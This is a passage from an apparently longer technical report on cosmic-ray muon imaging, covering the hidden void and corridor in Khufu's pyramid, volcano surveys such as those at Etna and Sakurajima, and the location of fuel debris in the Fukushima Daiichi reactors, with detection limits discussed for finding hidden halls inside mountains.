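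The telescopes nevertheless recorded two excesses, one from the gallery and one from the void. CEA's analysts took horizontal slices through their map of muon counts and looked in each slice for a bump above the counts to either side. This method depends less than Nagoya's on a correct model of the whole pyramid. The void's excess reached 5.8 sigma, a detection in its own right, made from more than 100 m away without anyone entering the pyramid.

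The void's cross-section seemed similar to the Grand Gallery's, but the physicists could not tell whether the void was level or sloped like the gallery, or whether it was one space or several adjacent ones. A thin wall across the void would not show, because the stone deflects muons, which blurs the image too much.

### The corridor behind the north face

ScanPyramids found a second, much smaller void near the pyramid's original entrance. Pairs of huge stone slabs, called chevrons, lean together like a gabled roof above that entrance on the north face. Builders normally used such slabs to divert weight from a space underneath, but it was unclear what these protected.

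The first signs of a hidden corridor came in 2016, from films Nagoya had placed in the descending corridor, the passage that leads down from the entrance. The films recorded extra muons from just behind the chevrons. The team announced the result that October. It then put films in the tunnel that tourists now enter through, and by late 2017 it could describe the hidden corridor as at least 5 m long.

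Nagoya and CEA then measured the corridor in more detail with emulsion films and gas telescopes at several positions, and published the result in *Nature Communications* in March 2023. The corridor is about 9 m long and 2 m by 2 m in section, and begins roughly a metre behind the chevrons.

The physicists could measure this small space more accurately than the large void because the detectors were much closer to it. There was less stone in the way, so more muons reached the detectors. Deflection also mattered less, because a muon deflection that misplaces a feature by 90 cm from 45 m away misplaces it by only 20 cm from 10 m.

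The corridor was also close enough to the surface for other instruments to reach. Engineers from Cairo University and the Technical University of Munich examined the chevrons with ultrasound and ground-penetrating radar, which records radio waves reflected from hidden surfaces. In February 2023 the team pushed an endoscope, a thin tube with a camera at its tip, through a gap between the stones. According to Vetogate's *"ScanPyramids" يواصل أبحاثه بهرم خوفو لدراسة الفراغ الكبير أعلى البهو العظيم* (2026) (roughly, "ScanPyramids continues its research in Khufu's pyramid to study the large void above the Grand Gallery"), the endoscope was at most 8 mm thick and damaged nothing. Its pictures showed an empty corridor with rough walls and a gabled ceiling.

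This is unusually good evidence for muon imaging, because people rarely get to look inside a void it has revealed. Muon imaging had indicated a corridor more than six years before anyone saw it, and had given its approximate dimensions before the camera went in. However, radar and ultrasound had also pointed to the corridor by then, so the endoscope did not test muon imaging alone, and hardly anyone expected it to find solid stone. One success also does not show how often muon surveys report voids that do not exist.

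No one had checked the large void this way when the physicists announced it. No known passage leads to it, and metres of masonry separate it from the nearest open space. French researchers worked on a small robot that could enter through a hole about 3.5 cm wide, but someone would first have had to drill the hole.

### A chamber or a gap in the masonry?

Egyptologists objected mostly to how others interpreted the void, and less to the muon counts. Zahi Hawass, a former antiquities minister who headed the committee of Egyptologists reviewing the project, said the pyramid was full of gaps and that finding another did not mean finding a hidden chamber. Mark Lehner, an American archaeologist who has spent decades mapping Giza, also thought the builders might have left a gap. They could, for example, have kept a trench open above the gallery while they moved heavy blocks to the King's chamber.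 Another idea is that the void takes weight off the gallery's roof, as a stack of low spaces does above the King's chamber.

Hany Helal, the Cairo University engineer who heads ScanPyramids, replied that the void was too large to be an accidental gap. His argument is about how the ancient builders worked. Researchers cannot settle it with muon imaging, because a burial chamber and an abandoned trench of the same dimensions let through the same number of muons.

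Muon counts limit one version of the trench idea, in which the builders filled the trench with loose rubble. If gaps make up a quarter of the rubble's volume, the trench would have to be about 32 m deep to look like an 8 m void from below, because 32 m of such rubble has the same mass as 24 m of solid stone and 8 m of air. Several smaller gaps, one above another, are harder to exclude.

The void's contents are equally uncertain, as PBS News's *How cosmic rays spotted a hidden 'void' within the Great Pyramid* (2017) noted on the day of the announcement. Alan Bross, a physicist at Fermilab, the US particle physics laboratory near Chicago, told VICE for *Government Scientists to Scan Great Pyramid With Cosmic Rays to Find Secrets* that a better survey could show that the space was not empty if it held enough material. Muons would reveal little about what the material was unless there was a great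 deal of heavy metal. An inspector would face the same problem with a hall full of computers, because racks of electronics contain very little mass compared with the rock removed to make the hall.

Physicists outside the project were less sceptical. Lee Thompson of the University of Sheffield called the finding very robust because three kinds of detector had each recorded the void. Film, plastic and gas detectors fail in different ways, so an equipment fault is very unlikely. The agreement does less to rule out a mistake about the pyramid itself, because Nagoya and KEK both measured from the Queen's chamber and both had to know how much stone was above it. CEA's measurement from outside the pyramid is therefore important, even though its statistical significance is the lowest of the three.

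Boatman (2023) reports in the American Physical Society's newsletter that in 2017 Lehner asked Bross whether Fermilab could verify the void in an independent follow-up study.

### The void in 2026

Nine years after the announcement, nobody has seen inside the large void. Helal said in a television interview that it is about 30 to 40 m long and about 8 m high, but that the team still had to establish its true dimensions. Youm7's *أبحاث جديدة لدراسة الفراغ الكبير بهرم خوفو* (2026) (roughly, "New research to study the large void in Khufu's pyramid") covered the interview on November 23, 2026. Because the project's rules forbid drilling or breaking stone, the team is also trying to work out which accessible point in the pyramid is closest to the void.

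For the current work, Vetogate reported the day before, engineers from Cairo University and the Technical University of Munich are taking acoustic measurements on the pyramid's faces, under the supervision of Egypt's Supreme Council of Antiquities. Sound reflects strongly where stone meets air, so the engineers could use an echo to find the distance to the void, which muon imaging measures poorly. Hisham El-Leithy, the council's secretary general, said the aim was to determine the void's position, dimensions and extent more precisely.

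The void is much harder to detect with sound than the corridor was. It lies about 60 to 70 m above the ground, where the pyramid is still more than 120 m wide, so the sound has to travel through tens of metres of masonry and back. Every joint between blocks scatters some of it. If the engineers record a clear echo from the right place, it will be the first evidence for the void from anything other than muons.

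In November 2025 the same two universities also reported two air-filled spaces just behind the eastern face of Menkaure's pyramid, the smallest of the three main pyramids at Giza. One was 1.4 m deep in the masonry and about 1 m high by 1.5 m wide, and the other was smaller and slightly closer to the surface. The researchers found them using radar, ultrasound and measurements of the stone's electrical resistivity, although some articles from 2026 wrongly credit muons. Near the surface these methods are faster than muon imaging and show depth directly, but they do not reach far enough to replace it in the middle of a large pyramid or a mountain.

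### A plan for much larger telescopes

The follow-up Lehner asked for became Exploring the Great Pyramid, a proposal to use muon telescopes far too large to fit inside the pyramid. Bross and Lehner had discussed the idea since 2010 and drafted a paper in 2012, but lacked the resources to finish the simulations. The Egyptian antiquities ministry approved the project in 2018.

*Tomographic Muon Imaging of the Great Pyramid of Giza* (Bross, Dukes and colleagues, 2022) described the design. Each 40-foot shipping container would hold two upright walls of scintillator strips, about 2 m apart. Four containers, stacked two on two, would make up one telescope, and the two telescopes would have about 1,300 m² of scintillator in total. The team expected more than 100 times the sensitivity of the detectors ScanPyramids had used.

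The telescopes would stand next to the pyramid for five or six weeks, then move along its base to the next position. The simulated survey had 36 positions around all four sides and took about two years. The team could use inversion to calculate a three-dimensional density map from these muon counts, much as a hospital scanner combines X-rays from many angles. The team hopes to find voids and also to distinguish cut stone from rubble or sand, which would help show how the builders constructed the upper part of the pyramid.

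A telescope of this type measures direction to about 1 degree, but for anything more than about 5 m inside the pyramid, the deflection of muons in the stone limits accuracy more than the telescope does. The stone deflects low-energy muons the most, so the physicists considered adding a third wall of scintillator behind a layer of lead or steel. A low-energy muon would change direction noticeably in the metal, and the analysts could discard it. In simulations, this removed 79% of the muons below 10 GeV and kept 92% of those above.

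Bross and colleagues tested the design on a simulated pyramid of solid concrete that contained spherical voids 1 to 6 m across. After the equivalent of about 1.7 years, voids as small as 3 m were visible some 110 m inside. They then simulated Khufu's pyramid with its known rooms, the large void and a hypothetical second King's chamber based on gravity measurements from the 1980s. All the large spaces showed up clearly. They estimate that the real void has about 60 times the volume of a 3 m sphere.

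These results are encouraging but come from favourable conditions. The analysts made voids visible by dividing the simulated counts by those for a solid pyramid of exactly the same stone, whereas nobody knows the density of every block in the real pyramid. The three-dimensional reconstruction, which clearly showed spheres of 2 m and larger, also started from perfect opacity values, with no chance variation in the muon counts and no errors in the assumed muon spectrum.

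The physicists expected a container to record about 20 million muons in a month, and planned to sort them into some 730,000 combinations of position and direction. Each combination would average about 27 muons, so the count along any single line of sight would have a chance variation of roughly 19%. The map would therefore have to rely on many lines crossing every part of the pyramid, and its accuracy would depend on how well the calculation combined them.

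The expected muon totals also differ. Twenty million muons per container per month comes to about 4 billion for eight containers over two years. Bross and colleagues aimed for roughly 100 billion, and VICE reported 100 trillion. If the lowest number is right, the images would be noisier than planned, or the survey would have to last longer.

Even the finished survey would leave out the chamber in the bedrock and the rock around it, which lie below the telescopes.

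A lack of money has held the project back. Boatman reports that the University of Chicago provided $150,000 in 2019 to develop the telescope, and that Fermilab matched it. Fermilab's *EGP ReStart* (2020), a set of slides from January, listed the funding for the full project as undefined and said the team would probably have to apply to the ministry again. In 2023 the physicists were still short of funds after the pandemic, though they had parts for a prototype with four one-square-metre detector stations. Bross told VICE that the full telescope would take two to three years to build and another three to image the pyramid at full resolution. The University of Virginia group, which designed the scintillator counters, describes the design as very close to complete and is looking for private and other funding.

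## Volcanoes: looking sideways through a mountain

CEA's telescopes at Giza stood outside the pyramid and recorded muons that had crossed it at a slant. Volcanologists use the same arrangement on a much larger scale. They set up a telescope on a slope or at the foot of a peak, aim it almost horizontally, and count the muons that come through the mountain from the far side. They need no tunnel, and nobody has to work at the crater while the telescope runs. Inspectors could in principle examine a mountain this way without entering the site inside it.

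A telescope outside a mountain images only the rock above the telescope's horizon. *An experiment of muon radiography at Mt Etna (Italy)* (Carbone, Gibert and colleagues, 2014) ranks this among the method's main disadvantages. Etna is about 3,350 m high and 40 km across at the base, so a telescope in the foothills would have far too much rock in front of it. Teams there take their instruments up to about 3,000 m and image single craters near the summit.

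The muons also have to cross all the rock on the line of sight, including any behind the feature of interest. A hall 100 m behind a cliff face may have a kilometre of mountain on its far side, and a muon must cross all of that rock to reach the telescope through the hall. A second peak in the background adds more rock, so teams look for a position with open sky beyond the target.

Few muons arrive at these angles, even through open air. In *High-definition and low-noise muography of the Sakurajima volcano with gaseous tracking detectors*, Oláh, Tanaka and colleagues (2018) give an open-sky flux of 0.5 to 10 muons per square metre, steradian and second between 5 and 20 degrees above the horizon, or about 4 to 86 muons per cm² sr day in the units used so far. The low end of that range is below the flux from overhead through 50 m of rock, which is about 13.

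### Asama and La Soufrière

One of the first clear results came from Asama, a volcano in central Japan. In 2006 a team led by Hiroyuki Tanaka of the University of Tokyo recorded muons there with emulsion film, the type of detector that Nagoya later used in the Great Pyramid. The image, published in 2007 and described in *Volcanoes muon imaging using Cherenkov telescopes* (2015), showed a region of low-density rock under the crater floor. Tanaka's team interpreted it as a magma pathway with a plug of solidified lava on top. The shape of that lava deposit agreed with airborne radar measurements, which gave the team a check independent of muons.

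La Soufrière, on the Caribbean island of Guadeloupe, has a lava dome about 500 years old. The dome contains masses of solid lava among rock that hot water has altered and weakened. Volcanologists want to locate the weak rock because a flank of the dome could collapse. Before measuring there, Lesparre and colleagues calculated how long a telescope would need to detect a body of solid lava 100 m across.

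The assumed densities are 2.7 g/cm³ for the lava and 2.2 g/cm³ for the altered rock around it. A muon arriving at 20 degrees above the horizon crosses 550 m of rock, with an opacity of about 121,000 g/cm² if all of it is altered rock. The lava adds 5,000 g/cm², or about 4%. The flux through the dome is 0.09 to 0.11 muons per cm² sr day, depending on the model of the incoming muons, and the lava lowers it by 0.010 to 0.012. By the feasibility condition, a telescope with an acceptance of 20 cm² sr would need 37 to 50 days to detect this difference at one sigma.

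In 50 days the telescope would record only about 90 muons from that direction, and the dense lava would account for a shortfall of about 10. A count of 90 typically varies by nine or ten through chance alone. Reaching five sigma in a single direction would take two and a half to three and a half years. But a body 100 m across would fill several neighbouring directions, so an analyst could add their counts together and reach five sigma sooner.

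Telescopes later ran at La Soufrière for long enough to record changes in the dome. *DIAPHANE* (Marteau, 2016) reports variations in opacity consistent with water turning to steam inside the dome, at the same time as new steam vents appeared at the summit. The vents make this explanation more credible because they are visible without muons.

### Etna in 2010: up to ten times too many muons

Two of the same physicists, working with volcanologists from Catania, took a telescope to Etna's South-East Crater in the summer of 2010. The crater is a cone about 240 m tall and 500 m wide at the base. The telescope stood about 650 m from the cone's summit and had two scintillator planes, 170 cm apart, each with 256 pixels. Most lines of sight through the crater crossed up to about 800 m of rock.

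The team planned to count for 150 days but got only about 30, because of technical trouble in the harsh conditions. In a 2011 conference abstract, *The feasibility of geophysical imaging using cosmic-ray muons*, Carbone, Gibert and colleagues blamed the short exposure for the lack of a clear picture. Their full analysis, published three years later, revealed a more serious problem. Up to ten times as many particles seemed to have come through the crater as the team had calculated.

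The calculation already used a very low average density for the crater, 0.7 g/cm³, which is less than that of water. The team had derived this figure from gravity measurements at 14 points and attributed it to cavities and rock full of gas bubbles. A more ordinary density would have made the mismatch worse.

Carbone and colleagues concluded that most of the tracks at low angles were false. A cosmic-ray shower contains many low-energy electrons and positrons. If one of them hits the front plane of a two-plane telescope and another hits the rear plane within 10 billionths of a second, the telescope records a single muon on the line between the two hits. These coincidences are rare, but very few muons crossed the crater. Between 5 and 20 degrees above the horizon, the team estimated that the false flux was up to ten times the true flux.

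To correct for this, the team fitted a straight line to the difference between the measured and calculated fluxes and subtracted it. This left an excess of muons near the top of the crater's central conduit and another towards its south-eastern side, where fissures and collapse pits were already known. Both make geological sense. But the correction relied on a calculation that assumed uniform density, so the team drew only qualitative conclusions about the crater's interior.

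They had chosen two planes partly to save weight, since each weighed about 80 kg, and partly because in 2009 Tanaka's group had reported good images from a two-plane telescope at Satsuma-Iwojima, another Japanese volcano. A 2012 review of that work, co-written by Tanaka, found that false tracks had biased those images too, especially near the bottom. *Radiographic visualization of magma dynamics in an erupting volcano* (Tanaka, 2014), a later study of the same volcano, used six scintillator layers with five lead plates between them.

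### Why the method fails in thick rock

The number of real muons drops steeply as the rock gets thicker, while the number of false tracks hardly changes. At La Soufrière, Lesparre and colleagues expected the flux to fall from 10 muons per cm² sr day near the summit to 0.01 at the base, where a muon crosses about 800 m of rock. With an acceptance of 20 cm² sr, the telescope would record 200 muons a day from near the summit and one every five days from the base, where even a few false tracks a week would outnumber the real muons.

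Lesparre, Cabrera and Marteau (2017), in *3-D density imaging with muon flux measurements from underground galleries*, say that muon imaging becomes difficult at about 800 m of rock, particularly for telescopes in the open air. *Imaging of underground cavities with cosmic-ray muons from observations at Mt. Echia* gives the reach of muon imaging as roughly 1 km of standard rock.

Open-air telescopes record more false signals because particles can enter them from behind. A simple telescope records the line a particle took but not which way it travelled. A particle that has scattered onto a slightly rising path and arrives through the air behind the telescope therefore looks exactly like a muon that came down through the mountain. A telescope in a tunnel has rock behind it, which stops most of these particles.

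Low-energy particles cause similar errors from the front. Some scatter off the air or the ground near the telescope and enter it from the direction of the mountain without having passed through the rock. Oláh, Tanaka and colleagues (2018) write in *Investigation of the limits of high-definition muography for observation of Mt Sakurajima* that background particles had energies below 1 GeV at one Japanese lava dome and below 5 GeV at La Soufrière.

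Extra detector layers remove most of the accidental pairs. In a three-plane telescope, a false track would also need a third stray particle to hit the middle plane at the same moment and at the right point. If that plane has 256 pixels, only one, or perhaps one of its neighbours, lies on the line between the other two hits.

Lead between the detector layers filters out slow particles, an option that Bross and colleagues also considered for the Great Pyramid. Oláh's team built a telescope with five lead plates, each 2 cm thick, for Sakurajima in southern Japan. A 1 GeV particle typically turns by about 60 milliradians in that much lead, and the telescope could measure direction to 2.7 milliradians, so the analysts could discard any track with a kink. In simulations, rejecting everything below a few GeV removed only a few per cent of the signal, the muons that had crossed thick rock.

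Timing can show which way a particle was travelling. *Three years of muography at Mount Etna* (Gallo, Lo Presti and colleagues, 2021) describes electronics added to a newer Etna telescope to compare particles' arrival times at its two outer planes. The planes were 97 cm apart, which a fast particle covers in about 3 billionths of a second. The electronics could measure time to about 1 billionth of a second, and the timing filter removed many near-horizontal tracks, but the measured times of particles from the front and the rear still overlapped. The team planned to lengthen the telescope to 2.5 m, which would make the time differences easier to measure.

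Lead and extra layers reduced the false flux in the first Sakurajima telescope to less than 0.01 particles per square metre per steradian per second. That limit is about 0.09 per cm² sr day, roughly the flux of true muons in the La Soufrière example. A larger version of the telescope later measured fluxes correctly down to a tenth of that limit.

Oláh and colleagues reported that the first telescope's counts agreed with their calculation through as much as 2.5 km of rock with a density of 2 g/cm³, well beyond the usual limit. The agreement means little at the far end of that range, because each patch of the map there would receive well under one muon in the 157 days of counting, based on the spectrum that Beatty and colleagues give for high-energy muons. Oláh's team interpreted only directions more than about 11 degrees above the horizon, where the rock was thinner.

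### Recent results from Etna, Unzen, Sakurajima and Vesuvius

The newer Etna telescope had three planes of one square metre each and stood 700 m from the centre of the North-East Crater. It faced the crater on one side and open sky on the other, so it could record muons that had passed through the rock and the open-sky reference at the same time. It ran only in the warmer months because snow buried its solar panels.

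In 57 days of data from 2017, an unexpectedly large share of muons came through a region about 200 m below the crater's edge. In December the crater floor collapsed. In *Muographic monitoring of the volcano-tectonic evolution of Mount Etna*, Lo Presti, Riggi and colleagues (2020) attribute the excess to a bell-shaped cavity or a set of large fractures that later gave way. The collapse is good evidence that the rock there was hollow or badly broken. But the team published this interpretation after the event, and its map shows the share of muons that passed through the rock, not the rock's density.

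In *Muography for structural characterization of volcanoes*, Oláh, Tercsi and colleagues (2026) compared muon results from Mount Unzen, also in Japan, with drilling and rock samples. They counted muons for 203 days in 2024 from about 2 km away. The densities they measured for the base rock (2.47 g/cm³) and a fracture zone (2.29 g/cm³) were consistent with the earlier samples. Lava that flowed onto the summit and flank in the 1990s had a density of only 1.57 g/cm³, which suggests that it has weakened since. Average rock thickness in the three regions ranged from 241 to 536 m, well within the method's reach.

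The largest installation of these telescopes is at Sakurajima. The volcano erupts a few hundred times a year, and nobody may go within 2.5 km of it, so the telescopes stand about 2.8 km from the craters. The first one, from 2017, had layers 80 cm square. By 2021 the total detector area was 7.67 m², and *Muographic monitoring of hydrogeomorphic changes induced by post-eruptive lahars and erosion* (Oláh, Tanaka and Hamar, 2021) reports that the telescopes could measure the density of volcanic debris in the crater region in 40 days.

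In *Magma migration beneath the active craters of Sakurajima volcano*, Oláh, Nakamichi and colleagues (2025) used ten telescope modules to track changes in mass under three craters from October 2020 to February 2024. Mass increased under the Showa crater before a series of eruptions began there in February 2023, and at one stage mass decreased under the two neighbouring craters. Satellite radar showed that the source of the ground's swelling had also moved towards Showa and risen to 350–450 m below the craters. The muon and radar results support each other, but they cover only one series of eruptions. A poster by Oláh (2026) shows that the observatory was still monitoring the volcano in March 2026.

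Each image from this study combined six months of data and divided the area under the craters into patches about 60 m wide. The 2017 telescope could distinguish points as close as 7.5 m apart at that distance, but a 7.5 m patch would collect 1/64 as many muons as a 60 m patch, leaving its density very uncertain. At Sakurajima, the number of muons therefore limits the useful detail more than the accuracy of the detectors does.

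The MURAVES project has three trackers of the same design on the slope of Vesuvius, about 1.5 km from the summit. Each covers one square metre and has four scintillator planes and a lead wall 60 cm thick. *Updates on MURAVES Project at Mt. Vesuvius* (Hong, Al Moussawi and colleagues, 2025) limits its analysis to the summit cone, where the rock is usually less than 1,200 m thick, and compares the cone's left and right halves.

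They found no obvious difference between the halves, whose survival rates were within 8% of each other. But measurements of the same rock by two of the trackers differed by up to about 30%. The team was still working on density measurements in 2025, although *The MURAVES experiment* (2022) had described a first measurement as under way.

### Telling a void from lighter rock

From a single position, a void and a long stretch of slightly less dense rock look the same. Suppose a telescope looks through 500 m of rock with a density of 2.5 g/cm³ and, in one narrow direction, measures 2,500 g/cm² less than expected. The cause could be a void 10 m long, or rock that is 2% less dense along the whole line.

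A second telescope to the west could distinguish a void from a band of light rock. If there is a void 10 m across, the western telescope would also measure 2,500 g/cm² missing in one narrow direction, and the two lines of sight would cross at the void. If there is instead a band of light rock 500 m long and 20 m wide, muons reaching the western telescope would cross only its 20 m width, and just 100 g/cm² would be missing, too little to detect. Lo Presti and colleagues think estimating density inside a volcano requires at least two viewpoints, together with other geophysical data.

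Muon images taken from several sides have already revealed fairly complex shapes. At Omuro-yama, a small volcanic cone in Japan, a team used them to map a central vent and three sheets of solidified magma spreading out from it. Such a survey needs suitable ground on more than one side of the mountain, with open sky behind the target from each position. A state that had agreed to inspections might grant access, but suitable sites might not exist.

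Muon counts show how much matter is missing along a line, and gravity readings at several points help to show where on the line it is missing. A gravimeter measures the combined pull of all the rock around it, and nearby rock counts for much more than distant rock. Gravity data alone usually fit many different arrangements of rock, but the muon data rule out most of these, so analysts look for a density map that fits both.

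Teams have used this combination to find a cylinder of solidified magma inside Japan's Showa-Shinzan lava dome and to map La Soufrière in three dimensions. Qi and colleagues note that the La Soufrière team used least squares, which finds the map with the smallest overall mismatch to the data.

A hall changes gravity only slightly. Digging the hall in the earlier example, 10 m high, 20 m wide and 30 m long, would remove about 16,000 tonnes of standard rock. Gravity would be weaker by about 42 microgal 50 m above the hall's centre and 11 microgal 100 m above it. (A microgal is about a billionth of normal gravity.) The average measurement error in the 2010 Etna survey was 10 microgal, not counting any error in correcting for the shape of the ground. Gravity readings could therefore help confirm a shallow hall, or one close to rooms that inspectors can enter, but not one deep inside a mountain.

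### A hall instead of a magma conduit

Volcano teams mostly look for features 50 to 100 m across or larger. The suspected cavity at Etna lay within a region of the 2017 map about 210 m wide and 70 m high. A hall 10 to 20 m across is harder to find because it removes less rock from each muon's path and fills a smaller part of the telescope's view.

Lesparre and colleagues' estimate for Etna shows the effect of path length. A telescope with an acceptance of 15 cm² sr, looking through 500 m of rock with a density of 2.5 g/cm³, would need 150 days to detect a change of about 1,500 g/cm² at one sigma. An empty space 6 m long would cause that change. Detection at five sigma would require a space about 30 m long.

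It would also have to fill the telescope's view in that direction, which would be about 25 m across at 500 m. An empty conduit 50 m wide would meet both conditions. A hall 10 m high would fill less than half the view, and muons passing above or below it would dilute the excess.

A larger telescope can combine finer directions to match the shape of a suspected hall, but it still needs enough muons. Suppose a hall 10 m high and 30 m wide is 500 m from a one-square-metre telescope, inside the 550 m of altered rock from the La Soufrière example. Only about 1.2 muons a day would reach the telescope from the direction of the hall. Even if all of them crossed 20 m of empty space, the hall would raise the count by about 10%. The telescope would need about 2,500 muons to detect the hall at five sigma, which would take nearly six years. It could detect the 100 m body of dense lava in about four months.

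Ten such telescopes would cut the six years to about seven months, and Sakurajima shows that an installation of roughly that size is practical. But the expected count would have to be accurate to well under 2%, and at Vesuvius two trackers of the same design differed by up to 30%. Comparing neighbouring directions within one telescope would remove much of that error, but not the effect of natural variations in the rock, which were large at Unzen. The density difference there between the base rock and the fracture zone, which averages 293 m thick, is equivalent to about 21 m of empty space.

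The uncertainty is greater in thicker rock. The density map from the first Sakurajima telescope had errors of about 0.15 g/cm³ in patches some 30 m wide. Over a kilometre of rock with a density of 2 g/cm³, that error is equivalent to 75 m of empty space, so a hall could easily go unnoticed.

A telescope outside the mountain would be more likely to detect a hall high in a narrow ridge, where the muons cross perhaps 100 or 200 m of rock. A hall at the end of a level tunnel from the valley is close to the worst case. From a telescope on the valley floor 300 m away, a hall 10 m high would lie within 2 degrees of the horizon. At Sakurajima, even a telescope with lead plates and extra layers recorded too many particles below about 10 degrees.

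## The Fukushima reactors: finding where the fuel was missing

A reactor building is a much thinner target than a volcano. A line of sight through Unit 1 of Japan's Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power station crosses concrete, steel and fuel with a total opacity of 2,000 to 8,000 g/cm², equivalent to 8 to 30 m of standard rock. A muon needs only about 4 to 17 GeV to get through, and muons with that much energy are common enough for a one-metre-square telescope to produce a useful image in weeks.

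In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami knocked out the cooling systems of Units 1, 2 and 3, and their cores overheated and melted. The Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), which owns the station, had to find the fuel before it could plan how to remove it. The fuel might still be in the core, near the middle of the steel pressure vessel. It might have collected at the bottom of that vessel, or melted through onto the floor of the larger containment vessel around it. The radiation inside was too strong for anyone to go in and look, as the International Research Institute for Nuclear Decommissioning (IRID) explained in *Commencement of Reactor Interior Survey Using 'Muon Transmission Method'* (2015).

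### A missing shadow

Fuel stops more muons than most other things in a reactor building because it is dense. An intact core of this type averages about 3 g/cm³ without its cooling water and is about 4 m across, so it adds some 1,200 g/cm² to a muon's path. If the whole path has an opacity of 5,000 g/cm², the core accounts for about a quarter of it. Fewer muons therefore arrive through an intact core than from either side of it, so the core appears as a dark patch in an image of muon counts.

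An emptied core has the same effect on muons as a gap of about 4.5 m in standard rock. A missing dark patch shows that the fuel has gone only if the telescope would have detected the fuel had it been there, so the physicists needed to test the method on reactors whose condition they knew.

From February 2012 to December 2013, a group led by KEK used muons to image a shut-down reactor in Tokai, north-east of Tokyo. The operator had already moved the fuel from the core to a storage pool beside it. *Imaging the Inner Structure of a Nuclear Reactor by Cosmic Muon Radiography* (Fujii, Hara and colleagues, 2019) describes images taken from three positions with scintillator telescopes one metre square. Two of the positions were just over 60 m from the reactor's centre, and the third was about 30 m away, on a neighbouring roof. The images showed a dark region at the pool and no heavy object in the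 core.

The group then divided the pool into one-metre blocks and marked a block as heavy if at least two of the three images showed strong absorption in its direction. The marked blocks formed two clusters with a total mass of 637 ± 95 tonnes, including the water between the fuel assemblies. The group estimated that this corresponded to 2,000 to 2,100 assemblies but did not compare the figure with the operator's records, so the test confirmed the fuel's location but not its quantity.

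### Units 1, 2 and 3

Radiation was a problem for the telescopes as well as for people. Gamma rays from radioactive caesium make scintillator bars flash and can cause false tracks, as stray electrons did at Etna. Outside Unit 1 the dose rate was about half a millisievert an hour, so a person there would receive as much radiation in an hour as from two or three months of natural exposure.

The KEK group took a small test detector to the site and surrounded it with different thicknesses of iron. Enough gamma rays passed through 5 cm of iron to disturb the tracking, but 10 cm made false coincidences negligible. The group built each Unit 1 telescope with three pairs of scintillator layers inside a box of 10 cm iron plates. Each telescope weighed 20 tonnes with its shielding.

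Measurements at Unit 1 began on February 12, 2015. After 26 days, TEPCO reported in *Reactor imaging technology for fuel debris detection by cosmic ray muon* (2015) that the core contained no lump of fuel more than 1 m across. A solid ball of uranium dioxide that size would weigh nearly 6 tonnes. The same image showed the containment wall and a cooling tank in the positions given in the design drawings.

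A telescope north of the reactor seemed to show something heavy in the core, but a second telescope to the north-west did not. When the analysts traced the lines of strong absorption from both telescopes, the lines crossed in the fuel storage pool behind the core. With only the northern telescope, TEPCO might have concluded that fuel was still in the core.

Fujii, Hara and colleagues (2020), in *Investigation of Unit-1 Nuclear Reactor of the Fukushima Daiichi*, later estimated the remaining mass from images that took 90 days to collect. They compared the strip of the image containing the core with a strip beside it, which removed much of the error from the uncertain muon spectrum. They found about 22 tonnes in the fuel zone, which originally held 160 tonnes of fuel assemblies. The combined uncertainty was about 23 tonnes, so the measurement cannot distinguish 20 tonnes from nothing, but the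 two-sigma upper limit is about 70 tonnes, less than half the original load.

Two groups examined Unit 2. Nagoya University and the engineering company Toshiba used emulsion film, as in the Great Pyramid, because they could install it quickly in a high-radiation area. The film also recorded electrons from gamma rays, but the analysts could reject these by the shape of their tracks. From spring 2014, the team made the same measurement at Unit 5, whose fuel was undamaged. Unit 2's core contained significantly less material than Unit 5's, according to Nagoya University's *名古屋大学が(株)東芝と共同で、福島第一原子力発電所2号機原子炉内部の宇宙線ミュー粒子による透視に成功* (2015; roughly, "Nagoya University and Toshiba succeed in seeing inside the Unit 2 reactor at Fukushima Daiichi with cosmic-ray muons").

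This comparison complements the one at Tokai because it shows how a full core looks under nearly the same conditions. The announcement gave no exposure time or masses. That September, the team estimated that 70 to 100% of Unit 2's fuel had melted, according to a news summary, *More than 70% of No. 2 reactor's fuel may have melted*.

KEK's group brought a smaller telescope, 50 cm square with eight layers of scintillator, to Unit 2 in March 2016. By then the dose rate outside the building had fallen to 0.1 millisieverts an hour, and requiring a signal from all eight layers removed most false tracks, so two thin sheets of lead around an aluminium case were enough shielding. At about 270 kg, the telescope was light enough to stand right against the building, where it had a steeper view of the reactor.

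The steeper view mattered because at low angles the muons are so energetic that even fuel stops few of them. TEPCO put the lower limit at 7 to 8 degrees above the horizon in *The Detection of Fuel Debris inside the Unit 2 Reactor* (2016). The bottom of Unit 2's pressure vessel was about 26 m from the telescope and 3.7 m above it, an angle of 8 degrees. At Unit 1 the telescopes had been further away, and the group could say little about the bottom of the vessel.

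The telescope for Unit 3 was again small and stood inside the neighbouring turbine building. The results below come from the KEK papers and two TEPCO reports, *Locating Fuel Debris inside the Unit 2 Reactor* (2016) and *Locating Fuel Debris inside the Unit 3 Reactor* (2017).

| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position of telescope | Outdoors, north and north-west of the reactor | Outdoors, against the west side of the building | Inside the turbine building |
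| Period of measurement | February to September 2015 | March 22 to July 22, 2016 | May to September 8, 2017 |
| Mass in the core before the accident | 160 t (fuel) | 175 t (fuel and control rods) | 210 t (fuel, control rods and structures) |
| Mass measured in the core | 22 t | 17 to 49 t | About 30 t |
| Uncertainty in that mass | 23 t | 19 to 33 t | At least 15 to 25 t |
| Mass measured at the bottom of the vessel (before the accident) | No clear result | About 160 t (35 t) | About 90 t (35 t) |

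The dates for Unit 2 come from TEPCO's final report. Fujii, Hara and colleagues (2020) say in *Investigation of the Status of Unit 2 Nuclear Reactor* that the measurement ran from March 17 to September 17 and recorded about 7 million muons. The range for Unit 2's core comes from subtracting the rest of the building in two ways, one using design drawings and the other using a neighbouring part of the image.

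Counting for longer would have improved these mass estimates very little. At Unit 3, chance variation in the muon count contributed only about 3 tonnes to the uncertainty in the core's mass, while the telescope's limited resolution contributed 15 to 25 tonnes. TEPCO warned that a further error might be several times larger, because its model of the building left out the steel bars inside the concrete and equipment installed after the accident.

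The teams checked their estimates against parts of the building whose mass they knew, and found large errors. The muon estimate for the area above Unit 1's core was 32 tonnes, compared with 72 from the drawings. Above Unit 3's core it was about 120 tonnes, compared with about 80. At Unit 2, the estimate for a section of concrete wall was 369 tonnes instead of 292. The KEK group attributed this excess to poor knowledge of muon energies at low angles, and reduced its estimate for the bottom of the vessel in the same proportion, from 197 tonnes to 156.

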